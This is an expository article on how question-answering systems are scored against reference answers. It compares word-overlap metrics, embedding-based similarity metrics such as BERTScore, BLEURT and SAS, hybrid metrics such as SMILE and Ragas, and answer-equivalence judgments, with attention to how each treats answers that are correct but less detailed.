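# Semantic similarity as a measure of answer correctness in question answering, and why it misses differences in granularity

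## How answers are compared with a reference, and what granularity is

Question answering is the task of answering a question in ordinary language. Researchers test question-answering systems on datasets that pair each question with a correct answer written in advance, called the reference answer. The answer being tested, now usually written by a language model, is called the candidate answer. Scoring a system means comparing these pairs of short texts. People can do this well, but a dataset may hold thousands of questions and a research group may want to score a dozen systems on it, so most groups use an automatic rule, called a metric.

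The oldest metrics compare wording. Newer semantic similarity metrics use a trained model to score how close two texts are in meaning. Both have trouble with a candidate answer that is correct but less detailed than the reference. If the reference names a town and the candidate names the country it is in, the candidate can score as low as a wrong answer.

### Comparing the wording

Exact match is 1 if the candidate is identical to a reference answer and 0 if it is not. Token F1 gives credit for overlap, where a token is roughly a word. Researchers took both in their present form from *SQuAD* (2016), which introduced a dataset of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages. Before comparing, the software normalises both texts: it lowercases them and deletes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". It then counts the shared tokens, ignoring their order, and computes

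$$P = \frac{\text{shared tokens}}{\text{tokens in candidate}}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{shared tokens}}{\text{tokens in reference}}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

$P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. If the candidate and reference share no tokens, $F_1$ is 0. If a question has several references, the candidate's score is the highest it gets against any of them.

If the reference answer to "When was Barack Obama born?" is "August 4, 1961", it has three tokens after normalisation: "august", "4" and "1961".

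| Candidate | Correct? | Exact match | Shared tokens | P | R | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August 1961 | yes | 0 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| August 5, 1961 | no | 0 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| the fourth of August 1961 | yes | 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 1961 | yes, with less detail | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The wrong date, "August 5, 1961", scores higher than two of the three correct ones. Changing the cutoff does not help, because any cutoff low enough to accept "1961" also accepts "August 5, 1961". Huang (2022) argues more generally in *'Tis but Thy Name* that no F1 threshold tracks correctness well.

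Other researchers have found similar failures, including wrong answers that score well and correct answers that score 0. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) give several from *SQuAD* in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*. One question asks what, besides many sunny days, is typical of the weather in Southern California. The candidate "rain" gets 0.67 against the reference "infrequent rain", although it means nearly the opposite. "Napoleon" gets 0 against "Napoleon's", as does "2 PM" against "14:00", an example from *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026). Scores also depend on how the software normalises text. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) lists "56,000" as scoring 0 against "56000", although a normaliser that deleted the comma would have made the two identical.

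Exact match errs almost entirely by rejecting correct answers. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, had people judge 141 answers from two recent models. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. A looser rule, which accepts any answer that contains a reference answer, rejected 19 correct answers but accepted two wrong ones.

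Exact match can reject many more correct answers when a model writes in full sentences. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) re-marked answers to 301 questions by hand. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of that period, scored 12.6% by exact match when prompted without examples, and 71.4% by human judgment. They also sorted the 493 correct answers that exact match had marked wrong. About half had the same meaning as the reference in different words, and about a fifth answered questions that call for a list. Another 15% differed from the reference in level of detail, as "1960" differs from "July 4, 1960" when the question asks for the date the fiftieth star was added to the United States flag.

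Wording metrics are still used because they are free, fast and perfectly repeatable. *BOS Summary* (2026) uses both on a dataset where systems copy their answers out of a passage, which is where these metrics do the least harm. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports them beside the verdicts of an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to decide whether a candidate answer is correct. Its exact-match scores are lower than the judge's because exact match rejects correct answers that contain extra words.

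### Comparing the meaning

To compare "2 PM" with "14:00", a metric needs some representation of what the texts mean. The usual one is an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes for a text. Training arranges these lists so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. Closeness is most often measured by cosine similarity, which for two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u_1v_1 + u_2v_2 + \dots + u_nv_n}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

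where $\lVert u\rVert$ is the length of $u$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a model gives "ultraviolet" the embedding (3, 4), "UV" (4, 3) and "power steering" (4, −3). Each has length 5. The similarity of "ultraviolet" and "UV" is (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96, and that of "ultraviolet" and "power steering" is (3×4 − 4×3) / 25 = 0. Doubling every entry of one embedding would change nothing, since only direction counts. Swapping the two texts would change nothing either, so the number cannot record which of the two is the more detailed.

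A bi-encoder embeds the two texts separately and then compares the embeddings. A cross-encoder takes both texts as one input, with a separator between them, and outputs a score for the pair. *Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics* (2022) notes that a cross-encoder needs both texts at once, so neither can be processed in advance. This makes it slow when there are many pairs. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) gives the example of finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences. Running a cross-encoder on every pair takes about 50 million runs, or some 65 hours, while embedding each sentence once and comparing the embeddings took about 5 seconds.

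Answer scoring rarely needs the time saved by storing embeddings, because each candidate is compared with only its own few references. Risch, Möller and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models* that storing the reference embeddings almost halves the running time, which is a modest gain. A cross-encoder can also weigh each word of one answer in the context of the other, which a bi-encoder cannot do. Among the metrics common in this literature, BERTScore compares embeddings word by word, while BLEURT and SAS process both answers together.

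### Granularity, and three things that resemble it

Granularity is the level of detail at which an answer names a thing, a place or a time. *Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of the skateboarder Tony Hawk's birthplace, which a speaker may give as San Diego, as California or as the United States. All three are correct, ranging from the finest, or most detailed, to the coarsest.

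Granularity differs from the amount of information in a sentence. "The skateboarder won the competition and set a new record" contains more information than "The skateboarder won the competition", but both refer to the skateboarder at the same level of granularity. Length doesn't indicate granularity either. When Ellinger and colleagues ordered pairs of answers by word count, the finer answer came first about 50% of the time, which is chance. The level of a name also depends on the question. In the dataset they used, which lists answers to each question from fine to coarse, "England" appears 487 times, at different levels.

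That dataset comes from *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024), as does the example question used from here on, "Where was Fiona Lewis born?" The reference answer is Westcliff-on-Sea, a seaside place in Essex, England. "Essex" and "England" are coarser answers. The reference entails both of them, meaning that if it is true, they must be true too. The entailment runs only one way, because someone who knows only "England" can't infer Westcliff.

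"Brighton" is a sibling answer, meaning a wrong answer of the same kind and level of detail as the reference. Like Westcliff-on-Sea, it is a seaside resort in England, and it would look natural in the same sentence.

"On Earth" is harder to classify. It is true and, like "England", entailed by the reference, but it gives the asker no information. Yona and colleagues call an answer trivial if someone could produce it from the question with the name blanked out ("Where was [X] born?"). By this definition, "Earth" is trivial and "England" is not, although "England" would be trivial if the question were where in England Fiona Lewis was born.

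A partial answer gives only part of what the question asked for. Kamalloo and colleagues cite the question "when was the canadian pacific railway started and finished?", with the reference "between 1881 and 1885". The candidate "1881" would be partial, since it gives the start date in full but omits the finish date. "In the 1880s" would be coarser, since it covers both dates in less detail. The reference entails both candidates, so distinguishing a partial answer from a coarser one requires looking at what the question asked as well as at entailment.

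A reference cannot confirm an answer that is more specific than it is. If the reference is "1960", the candidates "July 4, 1960" and "July 5, 1960" are both consistent with it, so checking the exact date requires another source.

Wording metrics capture none of this. Standard normalisation deletes the hyphens in Westcliff-on-Sea, leaving the single token "westcliffonsea", so "Essex", "England", "Brighton" and "on Earth" all get a token F1 of 0. Splitting the name at its hyphens would be worse, because "on Earth" would score 0.40 for sharing the word "on", while "Essex" and "England" would still score 0.

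Human labels can also mix differences in granularity with differences in wording. Risch and colleagues had annotators sort answer pairs into three classes, the middle one for pairs where one answer is less detailed than the other and follows from it. Their example is "Priestley" and "Joseph Priestley", which name the same man at the same level of granularity. When Feng and colleagues ran four LLM graders twice on the same answers, verdicts such as "coarser" and "partial" were among the most likely to change between runs.

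### Checking a metric against people

A metric is useful only to the extent that its scores agree with human judgment, so researchers compare them with human labels. Those labels depend on what annotators are asked to decide. Feng and colleagues asked annotators whether each answer was factually correct, without showing them a reference. They then compared the results with an existing dataset whose labels record agreement with the reference, and estimated that about 30% of the sampled answers marked incorrect there were correct.

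Annotators also disagree with one another, and raw agreement flatters them, since two people who both call most answers correct will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ the share expected by chance. Say two annotators each accept 80% of answers and agree on 90%. Chance alone gives 0.8×0.8 + 0.2×0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. Feng and colleagues report 0.74. Bulian and colleagues report 0.84 on a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha. Level of detail seems to be one of the harder things to agree on. Libovický, Helcl and colleagues (2025), in *CUS-QA*, found a kappa of 0.84 for whether an answer was correct and 0.70 for whether it was relevant, a label that required it to be suitably specific and not too general. The same label also penalised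 superfluous information, so the lower figure may not be due to granularity alone.

There are two common ways to evaluate a metric against human labels. The first is rank correlation, which measures whether the metric and people put items in the same order. Kendall's tau, for instance, is the share of item pairs they order the same way minus the share they order in opposite ways, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no association. Spearman's rho is the correlation between the two sets of ranks. The second is to choose a cutoff, count every answer that scores above it as correct, and measure how often the result matches the human label. The choice of cutoff can matter a lot. On the test data of Bulian and colleagues, token F1 matched human labels on 76% of answer pairs with a cutoff of 0.5 and on 83% with a cutoff tuned on other data. Its rank correlation was 0.69 in both cases, because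 changing the cutoff doesn't change the order of the scores.

Correlations also depend on whether systems or individual answers are being compared. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) sets out the usual distinction. A system-level correlation averages each system's scores and then compares those averages with the averages of people's scores, while a sample-level correlation compares the scores item by item. System-level correlations are usually much higher, since errors on individual answers can cancel out in an average. On the text questions of *CUS-QA*, BLEURT's correlation with human judgments of correctness was 0.88 for ranking systems and 0.55 for single answers.

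A metric's scores on single answers can correlate highly with human labels even if it gets one kind of answer wrong every time. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 50 match the reference, 45 are wrong and 5 are correct but coarser than the reference. A metric that gives 1 to the 50 matches and 0 to everything else agrees with people on 95 answers and has a correlation of 0.90 with their labels, but it marks every coarser answer wrong. These proportions are realistic, because when Yona and colleagues tested PaLM 2-L, a Google model, 49.5% of its answers matched the original reference, 5.6% matched only a coarser one and 44.9% matched neither.

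The error is small only when coarser answers are rare. Suppose a second system, which more often leaves out uncertain details, gives 45 matching answers, 20 coarser ones and 35 wrong ones. People would mark it 65% correct, against 55% for the first system. The metric would give it 45%, against 50% for the first, and so rank the worse system higher.

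## The case for scoring answers by similarity of meaning

A good answer gives the same information as the reference answer, even if it uses different words, so it seems natural to score answers by how close they are in meaning to the reference. For example, one dataset includes a question about whether the NFL or the Premier League makes more money, with the reference answer "National Football League". The answer "the NFL" scores 0 on both exact match and token F1, but 0.90 on the semantic similarity metric SAS, as Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus report in *Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics*.

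The method is also fast and inexpensive. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus timed several metrics on about 3,600 answer pairs, on a computer with four processor cores and 8 GB of memory. SAS took about ten minutes, BERTScore three and a bi-encoder two, compared with ten seconds for counting shared words. Kendre, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SMILE*, paid about $12 to have OpenAI's GPT-4o mark one version of one model on one benchmark, a cost that adds up if a team wants to test many versions during training. A fixed similarity model also gives the same pair the same score every time, which an LLM judge may not do.

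### BERTScore: matching words by meaning

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) begins with a problem in machine translation. If the reference is "people like foreign cars", metrics that count shared words score "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", because the first repeats two words of the reference.

BERTScore replaces shared words with similar ones. A language model such as BERT, which Google trained mainly to fill in missing words, reads the reference and produces an embedding for each token. It then does the same for the candidate. Because the model reads the whole text, a word like "bank" gets one embedding next to "river" and another next to "loan". The software computes the cosine similarity between every token of the candidate and every token of the reference. It keeps the best match for each token and averages these:

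$$P = \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{j}\max_i \cos(r_i, c_j), \qquad R = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{i}\max_j \cos(r_i, c_j).$$

Here $r_i$ and $c_j$ are the embeddings of the reference and candidate tokens, and $|r|$ and $|c|$ are the numbers of tokens. BERTScore combines $P$ and $R$ into an F1 in the same way as token F1.

Suppose the reference is "ultraviolet light" and the candidate is "UV", with a cosine of 0.9 between "UV" and "ultraviolet" and 0.5 between "UV" and "light". Precision is 0.9, the best match for the only candidate token. Recall is the average of 0.9 and 0.5, or 0.7. F1 is therefore 0.79, whereas token F1 would be 0. If the cosine were 1 for identical words and 0 for all others, the formulas would reduce to something very close to token F1. Like token F1, BERTScore therefore penalizes a candidate when reference words have no good match in it, which is usually the case for a less detailed answer.

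Raw BERTScores fall in a narrow range, so a score of 0.85 is hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues suggest scoring a million random pairs of sentences, using the average as a baseline $b$, and rescaling each score $s$ to $(s-b)/(1-b)$. With a baseline of 0.8, a raw score of 0.85 becomes 0.25. Rescaling makes it easier to choose a cutoff and doesn't change the order of the answers. Users can also give rare words more weight than common ones.

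The evidence in the original paper comes from translation and image captions, not question answering. On single sentences translated from German to English, BERTScore had a Kendall's tau of 0.55 with human ratings, compared with 0.42 for BLEU, the standard metric that counts matching word sequences. A harder test used pairs such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York", which share every word but differ in meaning. BERTScore ranked a true paraphrase above a false one 69% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the word-based metrics scored between 53% and 65%.

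### BLEURT and SAS: learning from human ratings

BERT was trained to fill gaps in text, a task that doesn't require learning which differences in meaning people care about. *BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) trained it to predict human ratings directly. The model takes the reference and candidate together and converts its internal summary of the pair into one number. The obstacle was data, because researchers typically have only a few thousand human ratings and translation systems keep changing after people have rated them.

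Sellam and colleagues therefore added a training stage that needs no human raters. They took 1.8 million passages from Wikipedia and made about 6.5 million altered copies by replacing words, deleting words, or translating a passage into another language and back. For each pair of original and copy, BLEURT learned to predict nine signals that software can compute:

- the scores of BLEU, BERTScore and another metric, ROUGE;
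- four estimates of how likely one text is to be a round-trip translation of the other;
- a classifier's verdict on whether the original entails the copy, contradicts it or does neither;
- whether the copy came from round-trip translation.

After this extra stage, BLEURT was trained on 5,360 human ratings of translations for the 2017 edition of an annual contest for translation metrics. Its average tau with human ratings on the contest's test data was 0.63, compared with 0.60 without the extra stage and 0.58 for the best version of BERTScore.

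Unlike cosine similarity, the entailment signal has a direction, so BLEURT could have learned from it that a coarser answer follows from a finer one and not the reverse. But the last training stage uses ratings of translations, which teach the model to penalize lost detail, since translating "Westcliff-on-Sea" as "England" is a mistake. This is a good reason to test BLEURT directly on coarser answers, as researchers later did.

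SAS is a cross-encoder too. For English, Risch and colleagues used a version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, that had learned from the STS Benchmark, a collection of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. They trained a German version themselves on a machine translation of the same data. SAS outputs a score from 0 to 1, and its idea of similarity comes from the raters' instructions, which Cer, Diab and colleagues (2017), in *SemEval-2017 Task 1*, reproduce:

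| Rating | Meaning on the scale | Example pair, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | "completely equivalent, as they mean the same thing" | a bird bathes in the sink; a birdie washes in a basin |
| 4 | "mostly equivalent, but some unimportant details differ" | two boys play video games, with and without "on a couch" |
| 3 | "roughly equivalent, but some important information differs/missing" | John is a witness and no suspect; John is no longer a suspect |
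| 2 | "not equivalent, but share some details" | birds leave the nest in groups; birds enter it together |
| 1 | "not equivalent, but are on the same topic" | a woman plays the violin; a young lady enjoys guitar music |
| 0 | "completely dissimilar" | a dog runs through snow; a racing driver drives through mud |

For the evaluation data of 2017, five crowd workers rated each English pair, and the average of their ratings became its score.

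This scale is the strongest theoretical argument for similarity scoring, because in principle it treats coarser answers well. "England" leaves out information that "Westcliff-on-Sea" contains, which fits a 3, or a 4 if the detail is unimportant. "Brighton" names a different town, which fits a 2 or a 1. A model that applied the scale perfectly would rank the coarser answer below an exact match and above the sibling answer, which is the order many graders would want.

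The scale is hard to turn into a working metric for several reasons. Whether a missing detail matters depends on the question, but the raters saw only two sentences, with no question. Those sentences came from sources such as news headlines, image captions and forum posts and averaged roughly 9 to 14 words, while many reference answers are a bare name or number. The scale also doesn't record which sentence has the extra detail. SAS can give different scores when the answers are swapped, but the differences seem accidental. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus found that it scored "11" and "eleven" 0.09 in one order and 0.89 in the other.

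### Testing the scores on question answering

The first test of BERTScore on question answering was discouraging. Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Question Answering Evaluation*, collected 1,300 model answers from three datasets, leaving out any that matched the reference exactly. Two of the researchers rated from 1 to 5 how closely each answer captured the information in the reference. They then computed Spearman's rho between these ratings and each metric:

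| Dataset | BERTScore | Best word-based metric |
|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA (plots of books and films) | 0.73 | 0.75 (METEOR) |
| SemEval (everyday situations) | 0.41 | 0.64 (METEOR) |
| ROPES (causes and effects) | 0.45 | 0.59 (token F1) |

METEOR counts shared words but also accepts synonyms and words with the same stem. It beat BERTScore on both datasets where Chen and colleagues tried it, though by very little on NarrativeQA. ROPES is hard for every metric because its questions often offer two choices, such as "tip A" and "tip B". The wrong choice shares most of its wording with the right one and has a very similar meaning. The researchers also let BERT read the question and passage along with each answer, which barely changed the results.

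Their objection applies to BERTScore in its default form, which uses embeddings from a model that was not trained on similarity. They suggested that further training might help, and Risch and colleagues later found support for this when they compared BERTScore using ordinary embeddings with BERTScore using embeddings from a model trained on the similarity ratings above. The comparison also included SAS, a bi-encoder and several word-based metrics.

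Their comparison used three sets of answer pairs. The first had 942 pairs from *SQuAD* and the second had 425 German pairs, each pairing two people's answers to the same question. Two of the researchers sorted the pairs in both sets into three classes (dissimilar, similar but with one answer less detailed, and equivalent), and a third settled disagreements. The third set had 3,658 pairs from NQ-open, a dataset of questions that people had typed into Google. Each paired a reference answer with a model's answer and had a label from an earlier competition (definitely incorrect, possibly correct or definitely correct).

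The researchers reported pairs with no shared words separately from pairs with some. These are the correlations with the human labels:

| Metric | *SQuAD*, none shared | *SQuAD*, some shared | German, none shared | German, some shared | NQ-open, none shared | NQ-open, some shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| BERTScore, ordinary | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
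| BERTScore, similarity-trained | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Bi-encoder | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| SAS | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Two annotators | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.57 | – | – |

Training on similarity ratings nearly doubled BERTScore's correlation on the *SQuAD* pairs with no shared words, from 0.27 to 0.52. SAS did best in every column of the results table. Where the answers shared some words, it agreed with the majority label at least as well as the two annotators agreed with each other, which is the best result for similarity scoring in the early literature.

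The size of SAS's lead depends on the statistic. The paper labels these figures Spearman's rho in its text but Pearson's r, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, in the table caption. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus recomputed both in *Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics* after removing duplicates, vague questions and some wrong labels, and their results confirm the caption. On *SQuAD*, Spearman's rho for SAS was 0.36 for answer pairs with no shared words and 0.74 for pairs with shared words. On NQ-open, it was 0.20 and 0.65. Similarity-trained BERTScore did slightly better on pairs with no shared words, with 0.39 on *SQuAD* and 0.23 on NQ-open. The two statistics may differ because SAS gives most pairs a score near 0. A few high scores can raise Pearson's r, while Spearman's rho also depends on the order of all the pairs near the bottom.

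The drop from *SQuAD* to NQ-open matters more for anyone who wants to score a model. The *SQuAD* labels record whether two people's answers are similar, and annotators had offered both answers as correct. Yet 57% of the pairs fell into the dissimilar class. This is partly because Risch and colleagues chose many pairs with no words in common, and some of the annotators' answers may have been wrong. But two correct answers can also differ in meaning. The paper's example of a dissimilar pair is "power steering" and "air conditioning", and either could answer a question that asks for one feature of a car. A metric that matched the *SQuAD* labels perfectly would give that pair a low score, so a system that answered "air conditioning" would be marked wrong if "power steering" were the only reference.

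NQ-open is closer to the real task because it compares a model's answer with a reference. The two answers share no words in 85% of its pairs, and a similarity metric can add the most to token F1 on these pairs. SAS scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.31 with the labels on them, so the scores account for about a tenth of the variation in the labels.

The middle class in the *SQuAD* and German data is directly relevant to granularity. Risch and colleagues give the example of a question about the number of plant species in the Amazon region, where the reference is "40,000" and the candidate is "tens of thousands". Exact match and token F1 are both 0, while SAS gives 0.55 and the human label, on the same scale, is 0.50. Similarity scoring gives the coarser answer about half credit here, as its supporters hope. However, this is a single example chosen to introduce the metric, and the paper doesn't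 report how SAS scored the middle class as a whole. The middle label means something else on NQ-open, because "possibly correct" can apply to an answer whose question was ambiguous.

### Names, numbers and missing knowledge

Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus looked at NQ-open answers that people had marked definitely correct but SAS had scored close to 0. Names made up the largest group, including place names and different names for the same person. Dates, numbers, acronyms and scientific terms also caused errors. Another category, "different levels of precision", covers pairs where both answers are correct and one is more precise. Their example is a question about when the sympathetic nervous system is active, with "constantly" as the reference and "fight-or-flight response" as the candidate. It fits the category only loosely, because neither answer entails the other.

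To improve the scores on names, they built a training set of 39,593 pairs from the names of American public figures on Wikipedia. In 14,131 of the pairs, both names belonged to the same person, such as the actress Lisa Marie Abato and her stage name, Holly Ryder. The rest were random pairs, which SAS labelled. Training on these pairs slightly improved similarity-trained BERTScore. On NQ-open, its Spearman's rho rose from 0.23 to 0.26 for answer pairs with no words in common and from 0.45 to 0.51 for pairs with shared words. On SQuAD, it rose by about 0.01.

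Recognizing that Holly Ryder and Lisa Marie Abato are the same person requires knowledge of the world, however well a model compares texts. Similarly, a similarity model needs information about where Westcliff is to give "England" partial credit when the correct answer is "Westcliff-on-Sea". Small models trained on captions and headlines have had little opportunity to learn this.

Another way to improve a metric is to train it on judgments of answers instead of sentences. For this purpose, Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues (2020) built MOCHA, a collection of 40,000 human scores for models' answers to questions from six datasets. A metric trained this way is still inexpensive to run and repeatable, but it learns to predict correctness, with similarity as only one clue.

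### Adding wording and facts: SMILE and Ragas

More recent metrics combine similarity with other measures. Kendre and colleagues at Salesforce designed SMILE for models that answer in full sentences. A correct long response can have a very different embedding from a one-word reference, so SMILE uses a small language model to rewrite each reference as a sentence, once, before any scoring. For a question about the conversion rate of an event, the reference "8" becomes "The conversion rate of an event is 8".

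SMILE then computes two scores. It measures similarity as $\text{sim} = (1+\cos)/2$, which runs from 0 to 1. Let $y$ be the response, $y^*$ the reference and $\tilde{y}$ the rewritten reference. Then

$$s_{\text{semantic}} = \text{sim}(y, \tilde{y}), \qquad s_{\text{lexical}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\text{EM} + \max_i \text{sim}(N_i, y^*)\Big),$$

$$s = w\, s_{\text{semantic}} + (1-w)\, s_{\text{lexical}}.$$

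EM is 1 if the response contains the reference and 0 if it doesn't. The $N_i$ are the short runs of words in the response, so the maximum picks out the phrase closest to the reference. The researchers set $w$ to 0.3. Their published equation also halves the final sum, which would cap the score at 0.5, but they describe a range from 0 to 1, so this looks like a mistake.

Exact wording strongly affects the total score in this formula. If a response contains the reference, EM is 1 and the closest phrase is the reference itself, so the lexical score is 1 and the total is at least 0.70. Otherwise, the lexical score can't exceed 0.5 and the total can't exceed 0.65. For the question about Fiona Lewis, "She was born in England" therefore gets at most 0.65, while "She was born in Brighton, not Westcliff-on-Sea" gets at least 0.70 because it contains the reference, "Westcliff-on-Sea".

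To test SMILE, four of the researchers marked 225 model answers as clearly incorrect, unclear or clearly correct. They took 25 answers from each of nine datasets, with three datasets each for questions about text, images and videos. Agreement between the markers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.71. The averages below are Pearson correlations with the human marks, calculated using the original short references.

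| Metric | Nine datasets | Three text datasets |
|---|---|---|
| SMILE | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Response contains the reference | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| BERTScore | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| BLEURT | 0.25 | 0.46 |

These are plain averages of the results for each dataset. The paper's overall figures for sentence embeddings and BLEURT, 0.49 and 0.38, are higher because they were calculated by treating negative correlations as positive.

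SMILE does much better than every other similarity metric. But checking whether the response contains the reference beats BERTScore, BLEURT and sentence embeddings, and by a wide margin on text. Experiments with parts of SMILE removed also suggest that matching words matters more than sentence similarity, although the paper's text and table conflict. According to the text, most of SMILE's performance comes from the lexical score. In the table, the correlation falls from 0.79 to 0.78 without the lexical score, and to 0.42 without the semantic one. The two rows are probably swapped, since a separate test found that SMILE does worse as the semantic score gets more weight. If so, similarity between whole sentences reached only 0.42 on its own.

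SMILE's lead over GPT-4o is less secure. When GPT-4o judged answers against the rewritten references, its average correlation rose to 0.78, against 0.79 for SMILE. That comparison used only 25 answers per dataset, so chance differences are large. For example, a correlation of 0.68 on 25 answers has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.39 to 0.85. On QA-Eval, which has about 10,000 human-marked answers, the two tied at 0.82. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so matching it shows little about how SMILE compares with current judges.

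Kendre and colleagues list further limits. SMILE doesn't use the passage, image or video, so it can miss errors that depend on them. Its scores depend on the quality of the rewritten references, and its weight may need adjusting for each task. They tested it only on short factual questions and didn't test coarser answers separately.

Ragas, an open-source toolkit for testing applications built on language models, combines similarity with a comparison of facts. Its documentation, Ragas' *Answer Correctness*, describes a score with two parts. For the factual part, a language model breaks the answer and the reference into statements and sorts them into those found in both (TP), those found only in the answer (FP) and those found only in the reference (FN). The factual score is

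$$F_1 = \frac{TP}{TP + 0.5\,(FP + FN)}.$$

The other part of the score is the similarity between the embeddings of the two texts. The final score is a weighted average of the two parts, with weights the user can change. So the toolkit still uses an embedding score but now also requires a judge.

In the documentation's example, the reference is that Einstein was born in Germany in 1879, and the answer is that he was born in Spain in 1879. The answer has the right year but adds "born in Spain" and omits "born in Germany", so its factual score is 1 / (1 + 0.5 × 2) = 0.5. The two sentences share nearly all their words, so their embeddings are probably close. If their similarity were 0.9 and the factual and similarity scores had equal weights, the wrong answer would get 0.70. The similarity score can also lower the total for a correct answer. In another example, the reference and the answer differ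 only in writing "January" or "Jan" in the date of the first Super Bowl, and the score is 0.95. Both state the same fact, so the missing 0.05 presumably comes from the embeddings.

Suppose the reference says that Einstein was born in Ulm in 1879 and the answer says that he was born in Germany in 1879. Under a literal reading of the definitions, "born in Germany" is an extra statement and "born in Ulm" is a missing one. The coarser answer then gets a factual score of 0.5, the same as "born in Spain", unless the language model that sorts the statements counts "born in Germany" as present because the reference implies it.

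## The case for asking whether the answer can replace the reference

Most similarity metrics don't take the question as input, and cosine similarity is the same whichever answer comes first. Critics therefore think similarity is the wrong thing to measure. A grader reads the question and judges whether the candidate answer would serve the asker as well as the reference does. Order matters in this judgment because a more specific answer can often replace a less specific one, but the reverse is usually not true.

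*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) examines methods that ask a model the same question several times and treat disagreement among its answers as a sign of uncertainty. The researchers built 1,000 pairs, each containing a correct answer and a copy with only the key fact changed. A general-purpose sentence encoder gave these pairs an average cosine similarity of 0.91. "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Madrid" share a topic and nearly all their words, so an encoder places them close together, although at most one of them can be right.

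The question can also make two different phrases interchangeable. Bulian and colleagues cite a *SQuAD* question about what types of teachers are retiring the most. "Secondary school" can replace "secondary school teachers" because the question already mentions teachers. If the question were about schools, the two phrases would mean different things.

### The definition and its four questions

Bulian and colleagues call the relation answer equivalence, although it isn't symmetric. Given a question and the passage that contains both answers, a second answer can take the place of a first one if it meets two conditions:

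- it contains at least the relevant information in the first answer;
- it adds nothing misleading and no excess of superfluous information.

A candidate answer can therefore improve on the reference and still get full credit. For the question of why Warsaw's flora is so rich in species, the reference is just "the location". A system answered that Warsaw lies in the border region of several big floral regions. That answer can replace the reference, but not vice versa. Its token F1, which is the same in both directions, is 0.14.

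To collect judgments, the researchers showed raters the question, the passage, the reference and the candidate, and asked up to four yes-or-no questions:

1. Is the candidate a completely different answer?
2. Would it give the asker at least the same information, with nothing important missing and nothing misleading or superfluous added?
3. Does it remove important information?
4. Does it add misleading or excessive superfluous information?

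A "yes" to question 1 or question 2 ended the rating. A candidate counted as equivalent only if the rater answered "no" to question 1 and "yes" to question 2.

The pairs came from *SQuAD*. For the training data, the researchers split the questions into five parts and trained five models, each on four parts, so that every model answered only questions it had not seen. Three other systems answered the questions in the evaluation data. After removing answers identical to a reference, the team gathered 23,260 ratings of 17,655 pairs. Raters judged 55% equivalent. They mostly agreed with one another, with an alpha of 0.84, and were unanimous on more than 88% of the pairs that several people had rated. However, these systems copy their answers from a passage, so many pairs differ only in where the copied text starts or stops. Raters may find it harder to agree on answers that a model writes in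 its own words.

### What happens to a coarser answer

Under this definition, "England" can't replace "Westcliff-on-Sea" as the answer to "Where was Fiona Lewis born?" A rater would probably say that "England" isn't a completely different answer but leaves out important information, the town, so its label is "not equivalent". "Brighton" fails question 1 and gets the same label. The raters' answers to the four questions distinguish the two cases, but the final label doesn't, so training a metric on that label doesn't teach it to score "England" above "Brighton".

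Whether an answer passes depends on which information is relevant. If the question were "In which country was Fiona Lewis born?" and the reference "Westcliff-on-Sea, England", then "England" would pass, because the asker wanted only the country. But "Where was Fiona Lewis born?" doesn't specify how precise the answer should be. Raters who see a town in the reference are likely to assume that the asker wanted a town.

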